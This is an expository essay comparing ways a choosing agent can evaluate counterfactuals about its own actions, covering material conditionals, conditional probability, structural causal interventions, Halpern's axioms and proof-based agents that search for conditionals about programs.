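# Counterfactuals about an agent's own actions: interventions in causal models and conditionals derived from axioms

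## What a choosing agent needs to know, and two ways to represent it

An agent making a decision compares what would happen under several actions and then takes only one of them. To do this it needs counterfactuals about its own actions, which are statements about what would happen if it took an action that it may not take. Decision theorists need such statements to define a rational choice, philosophers of language study what makes them true, and researchers in artificial intelligence want a procedure that a program could use to work them out. One procedure is to describe the world with an explicit causal model, set the action in that model directly and recompute the outcome. Another is to start from axioms about the world and the agent, and prove conditionals of the form "if I do this, that follows". The two procedures give the same answers in easy cases, but different answers when the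 agent's own behaviour follows from the axioms.

Decision theorists usually write the task as

arg max f(a), over all actions a in A,

which stands for the action a, out of the set A of available actions, with the largest value f(a). Once the agent has the function f, the rest is just picking the biggest number. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant point out that the formula takes f for granted: it presupposes that one can disentangle the agent from its surroundings well enough to see outcomes as a function of actions. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, stated the same need in terms of conditionals. A person who weighs a major decision should ask, for each act under consideration, what would happen if he performed it. The words "for each" matter, since an agent with a forecast only for the act that it will perform has nothing to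 compare that forecast with.

### Theories and models

*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) gives an example that shows how the two kinds of representation differ. Bob is in a hotel bathroom abroad and wants a hot shower. Of the two taps, the left has no label and the right is labeled "c". Whether he gets hot water depends on which tap he opens and on how the plumber connected the pipes.

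Bob could represent the situation as an axiomatic theory, a set of sentences that he takes as true and uses to prove other sentences. Two sentences are enough here: "the left tap carries hot water and the right tap carries cold", and "whoever opens a tap gets the water that it carries". To find out what would happen if he opened the left tap, he adds the premise "Bob opens the left tap" and derives "Bob gets hot water".

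He could also use a model, an object whose parts stand for parts of the world:

| | Pipes: hot left, cold right | Pipes: cold left, hot right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob opens the left tap | hot water | cold water |
| Bob opens the right tap | cold water | hot water |

Here he proves nothing. He picks a column for the pipes and a row for the tap, and reads off the water.

McAllester (1999) made much the same distinction and thought modelling the more natural of the two. He described axioms as statements that are at least approximately true of the world, and a model as a particular object that resembles the world, as a formal model of a computer chip resembles the chip. Kowalski, in *Logic without Model Theory*, favoured sentences. In his account, a reasoner records "there is smoke coming from the kitchen", adds general beliefs about smoke, ignition and fire, and derives that there is or soon will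 be a fire in the kitchen. He also noted that people often call such a set of sentences a "world model", which is confusing, and the word "model" is better kept for the object on which one computes.

An advantage of a theory is that it can leave a question open. If Bob knows nothing about the pipes, he can omit the sentence about them, and then neither "hot" nor "cold" follows. With the table, he has to choose a column or keep both. But a theory can also contain too much. Suppose Bob adds the sentence "Bob opens the left tap and no other". If he then adds the premise "Bob opens the right tap", he has a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The table avoids this problem because it keeps its bottom row whatever Bob does. A larger model might include an equation that determines Bob's action, but one can replace that equation with a constant and leave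 the others unchanged, which is called an intervention.

### The material conditional

How bad the extra sentence is for Bob depends on what "if" means. Logicians' simplest reading is the material conditional, on which "if P then Q" means "P is false or Q is true". Suppose Bob opens only the left tap. Then "if Bob opens the right tap, he gets cold water" and "if Bob opens the right tap, he gets hot water" are both true, because he doesn't open the right tap. Every material conditional whose "if" part describes an action Bob doesn't take is true, so the truth of these conditionals gives him no guidance about that action.

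No other connective of the same type will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples: if Janis Joplin were alive today she would drive a Mercedes-Benz, and if she were alive today she would metabolize food. Both halves of each sentence are false, but the sentence about the car is false as a whole (Joplin was a critic of consumerism) and the one about food is true. A rule based only on the truth or falsity of the parts would give both sentences the same truth value.

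Bonanno nevertheless defends the material conditional for the purpose of choosing. The defence depends on what the agent believes, not on what is true. A possible world here is a complete description of the case, including the pipes, the tap that Bob opens and the water he gets. Bob takes "c" to stand for "cold", so he considers only two worlds possible. The hot water is on the left in both. In one he opens the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he opens the right tap and gets cold. He believes a sentence if it is true in every world that he considers possible. He therefore believes "if I open the right tap, I get cold water", but not "if I open the right tap, I get hot water", which is false in the world where he opens the right tap. Both conditionals are true in the world where he opens the left tap, but that does not affect which one he believes.

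This needs two assumptions. For every available action, Bob must consider some world possible in which he takes it. And the arrangements of pipes that he considers possible must be the same for each action. Without this independence, he might pair the left tap with pipes that run hot on the left and the right tap with pipes that run hot on the right, and conclude that he will get hot water whatever he does. The information about cause and effect comes from the function Bonanno uses to build the possible worlds, which maps actions and environments to outcomes. For Bob, this function is the table above, so he is using the material conditional to look up an answer in a model that somebody has already supplied.

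Bonanno acknowledges that the defence fails once Bob has made up his mind. Bob then considers possible only the world in which he opens the left tap, so he believes every conditional about opening the right tap, including "if I were to open the right tap, I would get hot water". Bonanno's remedy is to interpret "if I were to open the right tap, I would get cold water" as a restatement of what Bob believed before he chose. That works for an agent that at some stage did not know what it was going to do. Several philosophers hold that every deliberating agent is in that position, a view Isaac Levi expressed as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

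Whether an agent can count on such ignorance depends on whether it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can think it through to the end without thinking about his own brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to improve, and that this world may also contain models or copies of her. She is smaller than the world and made of the same sort of parts, and no fixed channel separates her from it. Her action is one more fact about her environment, and if she understands herself well enough, she can work out what it will be before she acts.

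A follower of Levi might reply that an agent who has already worked out its action is no longer deliberating, so there is nothing left to explain. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the mere possibility of an agent deducing its own choice shows that nobody has a clear account of what the consequences of an untaken action are, even when everything else about the situation is known. Their argument does not depend on machines continuing to do this in practice. In their view, decision problems look easy on paper because the person writing one down has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and making that division is most of the difficulty.

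### Conditional probability

Many decision theorists would not use a true-or-false conditional in the first place. They would ask how probable an outcome u is given an action a, and compute

P(u | a) = P(u and a) / P(a).

Suppose Bob gives probability 0.8 to the hot water being on the left, and probability 0.5 to opening the right tap, regardless of how the pipes are connected. The probability that he opens the right tap and gets hot water is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.2, the probability of hot water given that he opens the right tap. If he lowers his probability of opening the right tap to 0.01, the result is still 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. But if he lowers it to 0, the formula becomes 0 / 0, which has no single answer because any number times 0 is 0. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has this problem whenever it knows its own source code and inputs. It gives probability 1 to every logical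 truth, so it is certain of its action and gives every other action probability 0.

Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* argues from this kind of failure that the ratio formula does not capture what conditional probability is. It argues that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, among them genuine possibilities with probability zero. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* describes the alternative of treating conditional probability as basic and requiring the formula to hold only where the division is defined. An agent may then have a value for P(hot water | right tap) even when it is certain not to open the right tap. But the formula doesn't constrain that value, so the agent needs some other reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.9.

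If an agent is always slightly uncertain of what it will do, the denominator stays above zero and the conditional probability is defined. It can still be a bad basis for choosing. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and bad things probably follow. If the robot keeps going left for this reason, it is reasoning badly, because the conditional probability describes a broken robot and the right path itself may be excellent.

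Having the agent occasionally try every action at random and learn from the results is not enough either. This yields realistic forecasts in many repeated problems, provided that the agent cannot predict when it is about to experiment. Demski and Garrabrant give an exception in which an interviewer can read a job applicant's source code. A single theft, committed as a random experiment, might go unpunished, but an applicant with a settled disposition to steal would not be hired. The agent's experiments show it the consequences of an unpredictable act, which can differ from the consequences of doing the same thing as a matter of course.

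Some theorists, including Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, conclude that an agent should not assign probabilities to its present choice. Bonanno follows them and gives Bob probabilities only for the pipes. Bob then adds up the probabilities of the table columns in which the right tap runs hot. The answer is 0.2, as before, but this calculation involves no division, so the answer remains 0.2 even when Bob is certain that he will leave the right tap alone.

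### The counterfactual conditional

That last calculation is close to the reading that Gibbard and Harper had in mind. A counterfactual conditional states what would be true if some condition held, even if it doesn't hold. Two well-known sentences about the Kennedy assassination show how it differs from the ordinary indicative "if". "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is false if the killer acted alone and nobody else planned to kill Kennedy. Counterfactuals are useful to a choosing agent because they do not become trivially true when their first half is false. Bob can decide on the left tap, know that he has decided, and still mean something definite by "if I were to open the right tap, I would get cold water".

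What he means depends on which facts he keeps fixed while he imagines the other action. The standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, makes the conditional true if the outcome occurs in the most similar possible world, or worlds, in which the action takes place. The difficulty is deciding which similarities count. Nelson Goodman raised a version of it in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a dry match in the care of someone who is determined to prevent a fire and would strike the match only if it were wet. If we keep the dryness fixed, the match would have lit had that person struck it. If we keep the person's determination fixed, the match would have been wet and would not have lit, which is the verdict the entry treats as intuitive. The second reading is an example of what philosophers call backtracking, which means supposing a different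 action by supposing that its causes were different. Backtracking may be sound as commentary on the match, but it is useless as advice to someone who is holding a dry match and wondering whether to strike it. The robot's worry about cosmic rays has the same structure.

An embedded agent faces a further obstacle. If its program determines what it does, then any other action is logically impossible and happens in no possible world, similar to ours or not. Conditionals with logically impossible antecedents are called counterlogicals, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover them.

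How far the counterfactual reading differs from conditional probability is also disputed. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues from assumptions that both camps accept that an agent's degrees of belief in counterfactuals about its own act collapse into ordinary conditional probabilities once we account for the agent updating on that act. If Fusco is right, replacing "given that" with "would" does not by itself produce a separate notion. The result helps little with acts that have probability zero, though, because updating by the ratio formula requires an act with positive probability.

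### Four tests

A method for evaluating actions has to avoid all the different kinds of failure described so far. It should pass four tests.

1. Every available action gets one definite value. For an action that the agent knows it will not take, the material conditional fails because every outcome fits, and the ratio formula fails because it yields no number.
2. The value of an action does not depend on the agent's rejecting it. The robot's low opinion of the right path fails here. So does a spurious conditional, which is a conditional about an action that an agent can prove only because it does not take that action.
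3. The forecast for the action taken is correct. Bob's reasoning is orderly and his forecast is wrong: the hotel is in Italy, "c" stands for *caldo*, which means "hot", and the left tap runs cold.
4. The agent can compute the values from what it knows. A definition that refers to the most similar world is no use to an agent that has no means of finding out what happens there.

The third test is the only one that can be checked directly against experience, and an agent can pass it while choosing badly forever. For example, someone might turn down a good job because she is sure it would end in disaster, and take a dull one that turns out as dull as she expected. All her forecasts about what she actually does come true. Her forecast for the job she refused is wrong, but she will get no evidence against it as long as she keeps refusing such jobs.

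## Intervening on a structural causal model

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Background variables get their values from outside the model. Each of the other, internal variables has exactly one equation, which determines its value given the values of the other variables. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, traces the use of such equations in the social sciences to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed them into a framework for reasoning about actions and counterfactuals.

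Suppose an agent has to drive into town. The direct road is wet on 30% of days, and driving on it is then slow and unpleasant. A detour avoids the wet stretch but always costs some extra time. The agent takes the detour exactly when the road is wet. A model of this needs one background variable U, the weather, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and three equations:

- W := U (the road is wet if W = 1 and dry if W = 0)
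- A := W (the agent takes the detour if A = 1 and the direct road if A = 0)
- Y := 10 − 6W(1 − A) − 2A (the agent's payoff)

The variables to the right of ":=" determine the variable on the left, but not the reverse. A wet road makes the agent take the detour, but forcing the agent to take the detour wouldn't make the road wet.

The last equation covers four combinations of road and action:

| | Dry road (W = 0) | Wet road (W = 1) |
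|---|---|---|
| Direct road (A = 0) | 10 | 4 |
| Detour (A = 1) | 8 | 8 |

Because of its habit, the agent only ever gets the 10 at the top left or the 8 at the bottom right. But the equation for Y also assigns a value to each of the two combinations that never occur.

To find out what would happen if the agent took the direct road, we intervene with do(A=0). We replace the equation A := W with A := 0 and leave the equations for W and Y unchanged. Pearl calls the resulting set of equations a submodel. The counterfactual Y_x(u) is the solution for Y in the submodel produced by do(X=x) when the background variables have the values u. In the road example, the counterfactual payoff of the direct road is 10 if U = 0 and 4 if U = 1.

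### Conditioning and intervening

An observer with a record of the agent's trips could estimate the value of each action by averaging Y over the days when the agent took it. The agent takes the direct road only on dry days, so the average for A = 0 is 10. It takes the detour only on wet days, so the average for A = 1 is 8. These averages are the conditional expectations of Y given A.

Intervening gives a different number for the direct road:

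- do(A=0): 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- do(A=1): 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8

Conditioning and intervening give different results for the direct road because they assign different probabilities to the road being dry. Learning that the agent took the direct road is evidence that it was dry, so conditioning on A = 0 raises the probability of a dry road from 0.7 to 1. Under do(A=0), the action no longer depends on the road's condition and so is not evidence about it, and the probability stays at 0.7. Both methods give the same result for the detour, which yields 8 in any weather.

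Both methods rank the direct road first in this example, though conditioning overstates its advantage. If the road were wet on 40% of days, the direct road would be worth 7.6 under intervention, and an agent that had to choose without seeing the road should take the detour. Conditioning would still give 10 for the direct road, even if it were wet on 99% of days, because the agent would use it only on the dry ones.

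The agent's habit has an average payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which is better than either fixed action because the habit makes use of the weather. The habit also affects what an observer gets from conditioning, as we can see by changing the equation for A and leaving everything else as it was:

| The agent's habit | Average given A = 0 | Average given A = 1 | Under do(A=0) | Under do(A=1) |
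|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour when wet | 10 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Detour when dry | 4 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Toss a coin | 8.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Never detour | 8.2 | undefined | 8.2 | 8 |

The two columns on the right are the same in every row, because an intervention deletes the only equation that differs between rows. The method therefore passes the test that an action's value must not depend on whether the agent rejects it. It would also give a sensible answer to the robot that avoided the right-hand path for fear of cosmic rays, because damage to its circuits is as improbable under do(right) as it was before.

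### From evidence to a counterfactual

Suppose the agent has seen that the road is wet and has taken the detour, for a payoff of 8. Pearl's procedure takes three steps to work out what payoff the agent would have got on the direct road.

1. Infer the background from the evidence. Since W = 1 and W := U, the weather must be U = 1.
2. Replace the equation for the action. A := W becomes A := 0.
3. Recompute everything else. The road is still wet, so Y = 10 − 6 × 1 × 1 − 0 = 4.

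The agent would have got 4 instead of 8, so it did well to take the detour. The 4 and the earlier 8.2 come from the same submodel, but 8.2 is an average over wet and dry days, while 4 is the value for a day the agent knows to be wet.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose a passenger slept through the first part of the drive and wakes up on the detour. He hasn't seen the road, but he knows the agent's habit, given by the equation A := W, and can use it to infer from A = 1 that the road is wet. He then deletes the equation to work out what the direct road would have been like. If he had deleted it at the start, he would have learned nothing about the weather from being on the detour.

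The agent cannot answer its question with conditional probability. It never takes the direct road when the road is wet, so the event "A = 0 and W = 1" has probability zero and the ratio formula gives 0 / 0. For the same reason, no record of the agent's trips, however long, contains a payoff for this combination. The value 4 comes from the equation for Y and is only as well supported as that equation.

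The procedure also determines what to keep fixed while imagining a different action, at least for the purpose of choosing. The background keeps the values the evidence supports, and so does everything the action doesn't influence. In the dry match example, do(strike) leaves the match dry, and it lights. An intervention never backtracks, because it deletes the equation that connects the action to its causes.

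### Why a false antecedent does no harm

On a wet day the equations imply that A = 1. If we kept all of them and added "A = 0" as a further premise, we would have a contradiction, and every payoff whatsoever would follow. An intervention avoids this by taking the old equation out before putting the new value in. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning Based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, write the operation as

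C′ = (C \ all equations for the variables in E) ∪ E,

where C is the old set of equations and E is the set of new ones. After the subtraction, C contains nothing about what determines A, so nothing is left for "A := 0" to contradict. The submodel again has exactly one equation for each internal variable. It makes no difference whether A = 0 was true, false or certain to be false in the original model.

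An intervention leads to a contradiction only if the supposition is itself contradictory. For example, do(A=0 and A=1) is impossible because it would replace A's equation with two conflicting ones. An agent choosing an action doesn't need this intervention, because its options are different values of A and it sets A to one value at a time.

Barbero and Sandu (2020), in *Team Semantics for Interventionist Counterfactuals*, put a conditional that works by intervention into the same formal language as one that works by restricting attention to certain cases. They evaluate sentences on a causal team, which is a table of the cases that somebody considers possible, together with the structural equations. For an observer who doesn't know the weather, the road example is a team with two rows:

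| | As things are | After do(A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | W = 0, A = 0, Y = 10 | W = 0, A = 0, Y = 10 |
| Wet day | W = 1, A = 1, Y = 8 | W = 1, A = 0, Y = 4 |

Barbero and Sandu call the restricting conditional selective implication. To evaluate "if A = 0, then Y = 10" as a selective implication, we cross out every row in which A isn't 0 and check whether Y = 10 in the rest. Only the dry day remains, so the sentence is true. To evaluate it as an interventionist conditional, we keep both rows, set A to 0 in each, and recompute. The payoff is then 10 in one row and 4 in the other, so the sentence is false.

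Bonanno's defence of the material conditional used the restricting kind, and it worked because Bob paired every tap with the same arrangements of pipes. The observer's table doesn't meet that requirement because it pairs the direct road only with dry weather.

Once the agent knows that the road is wet and that it will take the detour, only the wet row is left in the table. A selective implication with the antecedent A = 0 deletes that row, and Barbero and Sandu prove that every sentence of their language is true of an empty table. "If A = 0, then Y = 4" and "if A = 0, then Y = 1,000" are therefore both true. On a table with a single row, selective implication is the material conditional. The interventionist conditional changes the row instead of deleting it, so "Y = 4" is true and "Y = 1,000" is false.

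The combined language can also express reasoning from evidence to a counterfactual. Barbero and Sandu use Pearl's example of finding the probability that a patient who died under treatment would have recovered without it. They restrict the table to patients who received the treatment and died, intervene to remove the treatment, and then look at the outcome. For the road, the corresponding sentence is "if Y = 8, then, had A been 0, Y would have been 4". Only the wet row has a payoff of 8, and setting A to 0 changes that payoff to 4. If we intervened first, neither row would have a payoff of 8, and the restriction would leave an empty table.

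A team also shows which regularities an agent can rely on when it acts. In the observer's table, anyone who knows the action A can work out the weather W. But no equation makes W depend on A, and the regularity fails under do(A=0), because A is then 0 in both rows while W still differs. Conditioning went wrong by treating this regularity as if it would still hold if the agent acted differently.

### Feedback

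All of this assumed that the equations have exactly one solution after an intervention. This is true if the model is acyclic, meaning that we can list the internal variables so that each variable's equation uses no internal variables except those earlier in the list. For the road, the list is W, A, Y. We can then solve the equations in that order, and each gives exactly one value. Replacing an equation with a constant can only remove dependencies, so every submodel of an acyclic model is also acyclic. Every available action therefore gets exactly one value for each state of the background.

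A model whose variables influence one another in a circle can still have a single solution. Halpern gives the pair X := Y and Y := −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. Only X = 0, Y = 0 satisfies both equations, and intervening to set either variable determines the other. Other circular models can have several solutions. If Ann goes to a party exactly when Bob goes, and Bob goes exactly when Ann goes, then either both go or neither does, and the equations don't determine which.

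An intervention may also leave the model with no solution. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to invite Ann and Bob, and neither will come uninvited. If invited, Ann will come exactly when Bob comes, and Bob will come exactly when Ann stays away. Then do(no invitation) has a solution, in which both stay at home, but do(invitation) has none, because the two conditions can't both be met. Halpern counts a statement about an intervention as true if it holds in all solutions of the submodel, so when there are no solutions, every such statement is trivially true. "If the agent invites them, Ann will come" and "if the agent invites them, Ann will stay at home" are then both true. The material conditional has the same defect, which the interventional method seemed to avoid.

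One way to understand a cyclic model is to add time. Each variable becomes a series of variables, one for each moment, that depend only on earlier moments, so the new model is acyclic. In it, Ann and Bob keep changing their minds in response to each other, and the original equations have no solution because this process never settles down. On this reading, solutions of a cyclic model are equilibria, like a price at which supply meets demand. An agent that needs a forecast for a particular evening would do better with the model that includes time.

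### Axioms for interventions

David Galles and Pearl looked for laws that hold for interventions regardless of what the model is about. Three of these laws have names that recur in the literature. In them, X, Z and Y are any internal variables, u is a state of the background, and a subscript lists the values an intervention sets.

- Effectiveness: X_x(u) = x. After X has been set to x, X has the value x, whatever other variables the intervention sets.
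- Composition: if Z_x(u) = z, then Y_xz(u) = Y_x(u). If Z would have the value z anyway, setting it to z changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if Y_xz(u) = y and Z_xy(u) = z, then Y_x(u) = y. If setting Z to z leads to Y = y, and setting Y to y leads to Z = z, then Y already has the value y without either setting.

Effectiveness guarantees that an agent's forecast for an action describes a world in which the agent takes that action. The forecast for the direct road describes a world in which the agent is on the direct road, even if the agent has a firm habit of avoiding it. Without effectiveness, the forecast could follow the habit and place the agent on a different road.

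Composition implies that an agent with a correct model correctly forecasts what will follow from the action it actually takes. On a wet day, for example, the agent takes the detour anyway, so do(A=1) changes nothing, and the forecast for the detour is the 8 that the agent actually gets. But an agent's model may be wrong, so Bob in his Italian hotel could satisfy composition and still get the wrong water.

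Reversibility matters mainly for models with feedback, since in an acyclic model it follows from the other laws. It fails in the case of Ann and Bob, each of whom comes exactly when the other does. Setting Ann to come brings Bob, and setting Bob to come brings Ann, but without any intervention both could stay at home. A weaker version holds for all causal models, and here it implies only that both come in some solution. Reversibility also requires Y and Z to be different variables, a condition that Galles and Pearl omitted, as did Halpern in his first paper on the subject. Without this condition, one could conclude from "setting Y to y makes it y" that Y was y all along.

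Halpern added to these laws some basic logic and the requirement that each variable has exactly one value after an intervention. He proved that the resulting system is sound and complete for models in which every intervention has exactly one solution, meaning that it proves exactly the statements that are true in all of those models. For acyclic models, he replaced reversibility with a law that forbids cycles of influence of any length. Forbidding two variables from influencing each other isn't enough, because three variables can form a cycle in which no two do. For models with several solutions or none, he needed a richer language that distinguishes "in every solution" from "in some solution", and he proved completeness there as well. Galles and Pearl had proved completeness earlier, but only for models with a causal order given in advance.

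These axioms describe interventions in general. They are equally true of roads, taps and parties, so they don't imply that the agent loses 6 points when the road is wet. That information is in the equations of the particular model. In Bob's axiomatic theory, by contrast, "the left tap carries hot water" was itself an axiom. The general axioms also don't include anything about what this agent does. Even if we add the statement that A = 1, it doesn't contradict the statement that A = 0 after do(A=0), because the added statement describes A without an intervention.

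An agent with an acyclic model can choose by solving the equations in order, once for each action and each relevant state of the background, without needing to prove anything from these laws. A more general question is whether a given statement about interventions is true in at least one acyclic model. Halpern showed that this question is NP-complete, and computer scientists know of no fast method that solves all problems in that class.

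### Closest possible worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis's account of counterfactuals leaves open what makes one possible world closer than another, and a causal model supplies an answer. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) uses the example of a forest in which lightning has struck, an arsonist has dropped a match, and there is a fire. If either source of fire is sufficient, the equation for the fire implies that the forest would have burned without the match, so the closest world without the match has lightning and a fire. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the closest such world has lightning and no fire. The events are the same in both cases, and only the equation differs.

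Halpern proved that, for every acyclic model, possible worlds can be arranged by closeness so that the closest world in which X = x is the solution of the submodel for do(X=x). The same statements about interventions are then true in the model and in the arrangement of worlds. An arrangement has a matching acyclic model if and only if its variables can be ordered so that setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Lewis's theory also allows other arrangements, including some that violate reversibility. So an agent that intervenes on an acyclic model is also reasoning about closest worlds in Lewis's sense, but it can compute which worlds those are.

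The match fails for cyclic models, even if every intervention has exactly one solution. Halpern's counterexample has three variables, which we can picture as lamps in a ring. Each lamp is on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. If nobody touches them, all three are off. Switching on any one lamp lights the lamp after it and leaves the third off.

No ordering of worlds by closeness can reproduce this. If lamp 1 is on in the closest world where at least one lamp is on, then that world is also the closest one where lamp 1 is on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But because lamp 2 is on, it is also the closest world where lamp 2 is on, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. Starting with lamp 2 or lamp 3 leads to the same kind of contradiction.

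Galles and Pearl argued that acyclic causal models impose no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern accepts a version of this claim in which the order of the variables is also built into Lewis's worlds, but he rejects their argument for it. They set aside one of Lewis's axioms, about antecedents containing "or", because an intervention can't set a variable to "this value or that one". The argument about the lamps shows that this was a mistake, because it begins and ends with statements about single lamps but requires supposing along the way that lamp 1 or lamp 2 or lamp 3 is on.

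Halpern suspects that cyclic models with unique solutions, such as the model of the lamps, are poor models of causation, and says he knows of no interesting real situation that they capture. If he is right, the disagreement with Lewis matters very little to an agent choosing an action. The restriction on "or" is a more practical limit. An agent can't directly evaluate "if I took the detour or stayed at home", and has to evaluate the two options separately. It should usually do this anyway, since it will have to settle on one of them.

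### Counterfactuals without interventions

Lewis called the change that makes a counterfactual supposition true a "small miracle", a minor violation of the laws that otherwise hold. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues define this precisely without using interventions. Each possible state is a set of causal rules together with a list of facts that obey them. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the set of rules.

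This notion of closeness doesn't always determine which rule has to be given up. In their example, a video game character jumps if the player presses key 3, but the player isn't pressing anything and the character is standing still. In one of the closest states where the player presses key 3, the rule still holds and the character jumps. In another, equally close, the character keeps standing still, which preserves one more fact but breaks the rule. So it is true that the character might jump if the player pressed key 3, but false that it would. To get "would", one has to add to the supposition that the rule about key 3 still holds.

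That is too weak for a player deciding which key to press. He wants to know what key 3 does, and he can find out with an intervention, because setting the key doesn't change the rule that determines the jump from the key.

The same freedom helps identify what caused a past event. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle therefore still breaks under the intervention "Suzy doesn't throw", even though her throw was the cause. Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles this by allowing further interventions that hold other variables at their actual values, such as the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues reach the same verdict using only closeness between states. In one of the closest states where Suzy doesn't throw,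 Billy's rock still doesn't hit, so the bottle might have survived. If Billy hadn't thrown, it would still have broken. They prove that the two definitions agree whenever the causal graph is acyclic, and conclude that the concept of an actual cause doesn't require interventions. Their theorem is about the causes of a known event, where it is enough that the outcome might have been different, so it doesn't supply the definite value that an agent needs for each action before choosing.

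## Deriving conditionals from axioms about the world and the agent

An intervention requires a model that already has a separate variable for the agent's action. A program that runs inside a larger program doesn't start with such a model. At best it has the source code of both programs, and its action is whatever its own code makes it do. A proof-based agent works from the source code alone. It takes a description of the two programs as axioms, searches for proofs about what its actions lead to, and chooses according to what it finds.

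### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave an early design, which builds on ideas of Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. The world is a program U() that takes no input and returns a payoff. Somewhere in its text it calls the agent's program A(), which returns a number standing for an action. Both programs are deterministic and the agent can read both, so the only things it doesn't know are those it hasn't yet worked out. It chooses as follows:

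1. Go through all proofs up to some fixed length, and note every theorem of the form A()=a → U()=u. The arrow is the material conditional.
2. Pick the theorem with the largest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor. One box contains 1,000 dollars. A second box contains a million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. In the program, the prediction is just one more call to A(). If 1 stands for taking the second box only and 2 for taking both, the agent can substitute these numbers into the text of U() and prove

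- A()=1 → U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 → U()=1,000

The agent returns 1 and gets the million. Because A() returns only one number, one of the two conditionals has a false antecedent, but that causes no problem here.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a variant in which the agent considers outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, the agent checks whether some action can be proved to lead to it in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The environment is itself a program, so the agent can prove what its action implies for that program's output. The paper notes that this method also avoids having to locate the agent in its environment. A causal graph needs a single node for the action, and it isn't obvious how to get one from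 an accurate description of the world, in which the action arises from a large number of transistors. The proof search needs no graph, and a proof can trace the dependence even if the world's program depends on the agent's output indirectly.

Conditionals derived from axioms also capture dependence through copies. Suppose the agent A() plays a game against B(), a program with different text that provably returns the same output. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The theory proves A()=B(), so it also proves that cooperating leads to 2 and defecting leads to 1, and the agent cooperates. If we instead replace only A's equation in a causal model, B's action stays the same. If B cooperates with probability p, cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. Many decision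 theorists think defecting is rational even here, while Soares and Fallenstein think it is a mistake. Either way, the proof-based agent takes the connection into account even though no one specified that B() is a copy.

The world's program may not mention A(). *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) points out that an agent of this kind controls programs that take no parameters. The output of such a program is already fixed, and the agent's control consists in what it can prove about how that output depends on the agent's own output.

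The design goes wrong, or falls back on a default, when the theory is too weak to determine what an action leads to, and it doesn't handle chance. Slepnev called it "completely impractical", and Soares and Fallenstein offer their variant, which requires answering an uncomputable question, as a definition of the best choice rather than a program to run. More seriously, even a perfect search can find conditionals that aren't worth acting on.

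### When the theory refutes the action

Soares and Fallenstein apply their procedure to a program that doesn't choose at all. The available actions are High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. The program A() consists of the single instruction to return Low. The theory can read this instruction, so it proves that A() is not Med. Every material conditional with the antecedent A()=Med is then a theorem, including these two:

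- A()=Med → U()=3
- A()=Med → U()=1

The two theorems are incompatible as forecasts, and neither gives the correct payoff of 2. But they are consistent as material conditionals, since both are true if A() isn't Med. The procedure begins with the best outcome, 3. If it happens to test Med before High, it finds the first theorem and reports that Med is the best action.

A proof-based agent that evaluates itself has some protection against this. If its theory proved that it wouldn't take some action, the theory would also prove that this action leads to the highest payoff on the list. The agent would then take the action, making the first theorem false. If the axioms are true of the programs, this can't happen, so the agent never acts on a conditional whose antecedent its theory has refuted. Slepnev's agent has the same protection if its search is long enough to get from the refutation to the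 absurdly high payoff.

But the protection applies only to the action the agent takes. A reader of Slepnev's post considered an agent that finds A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. The agent takes action 2, and the argument guarantees that it gets 1,000, but not that action 1 would have yielded 5.

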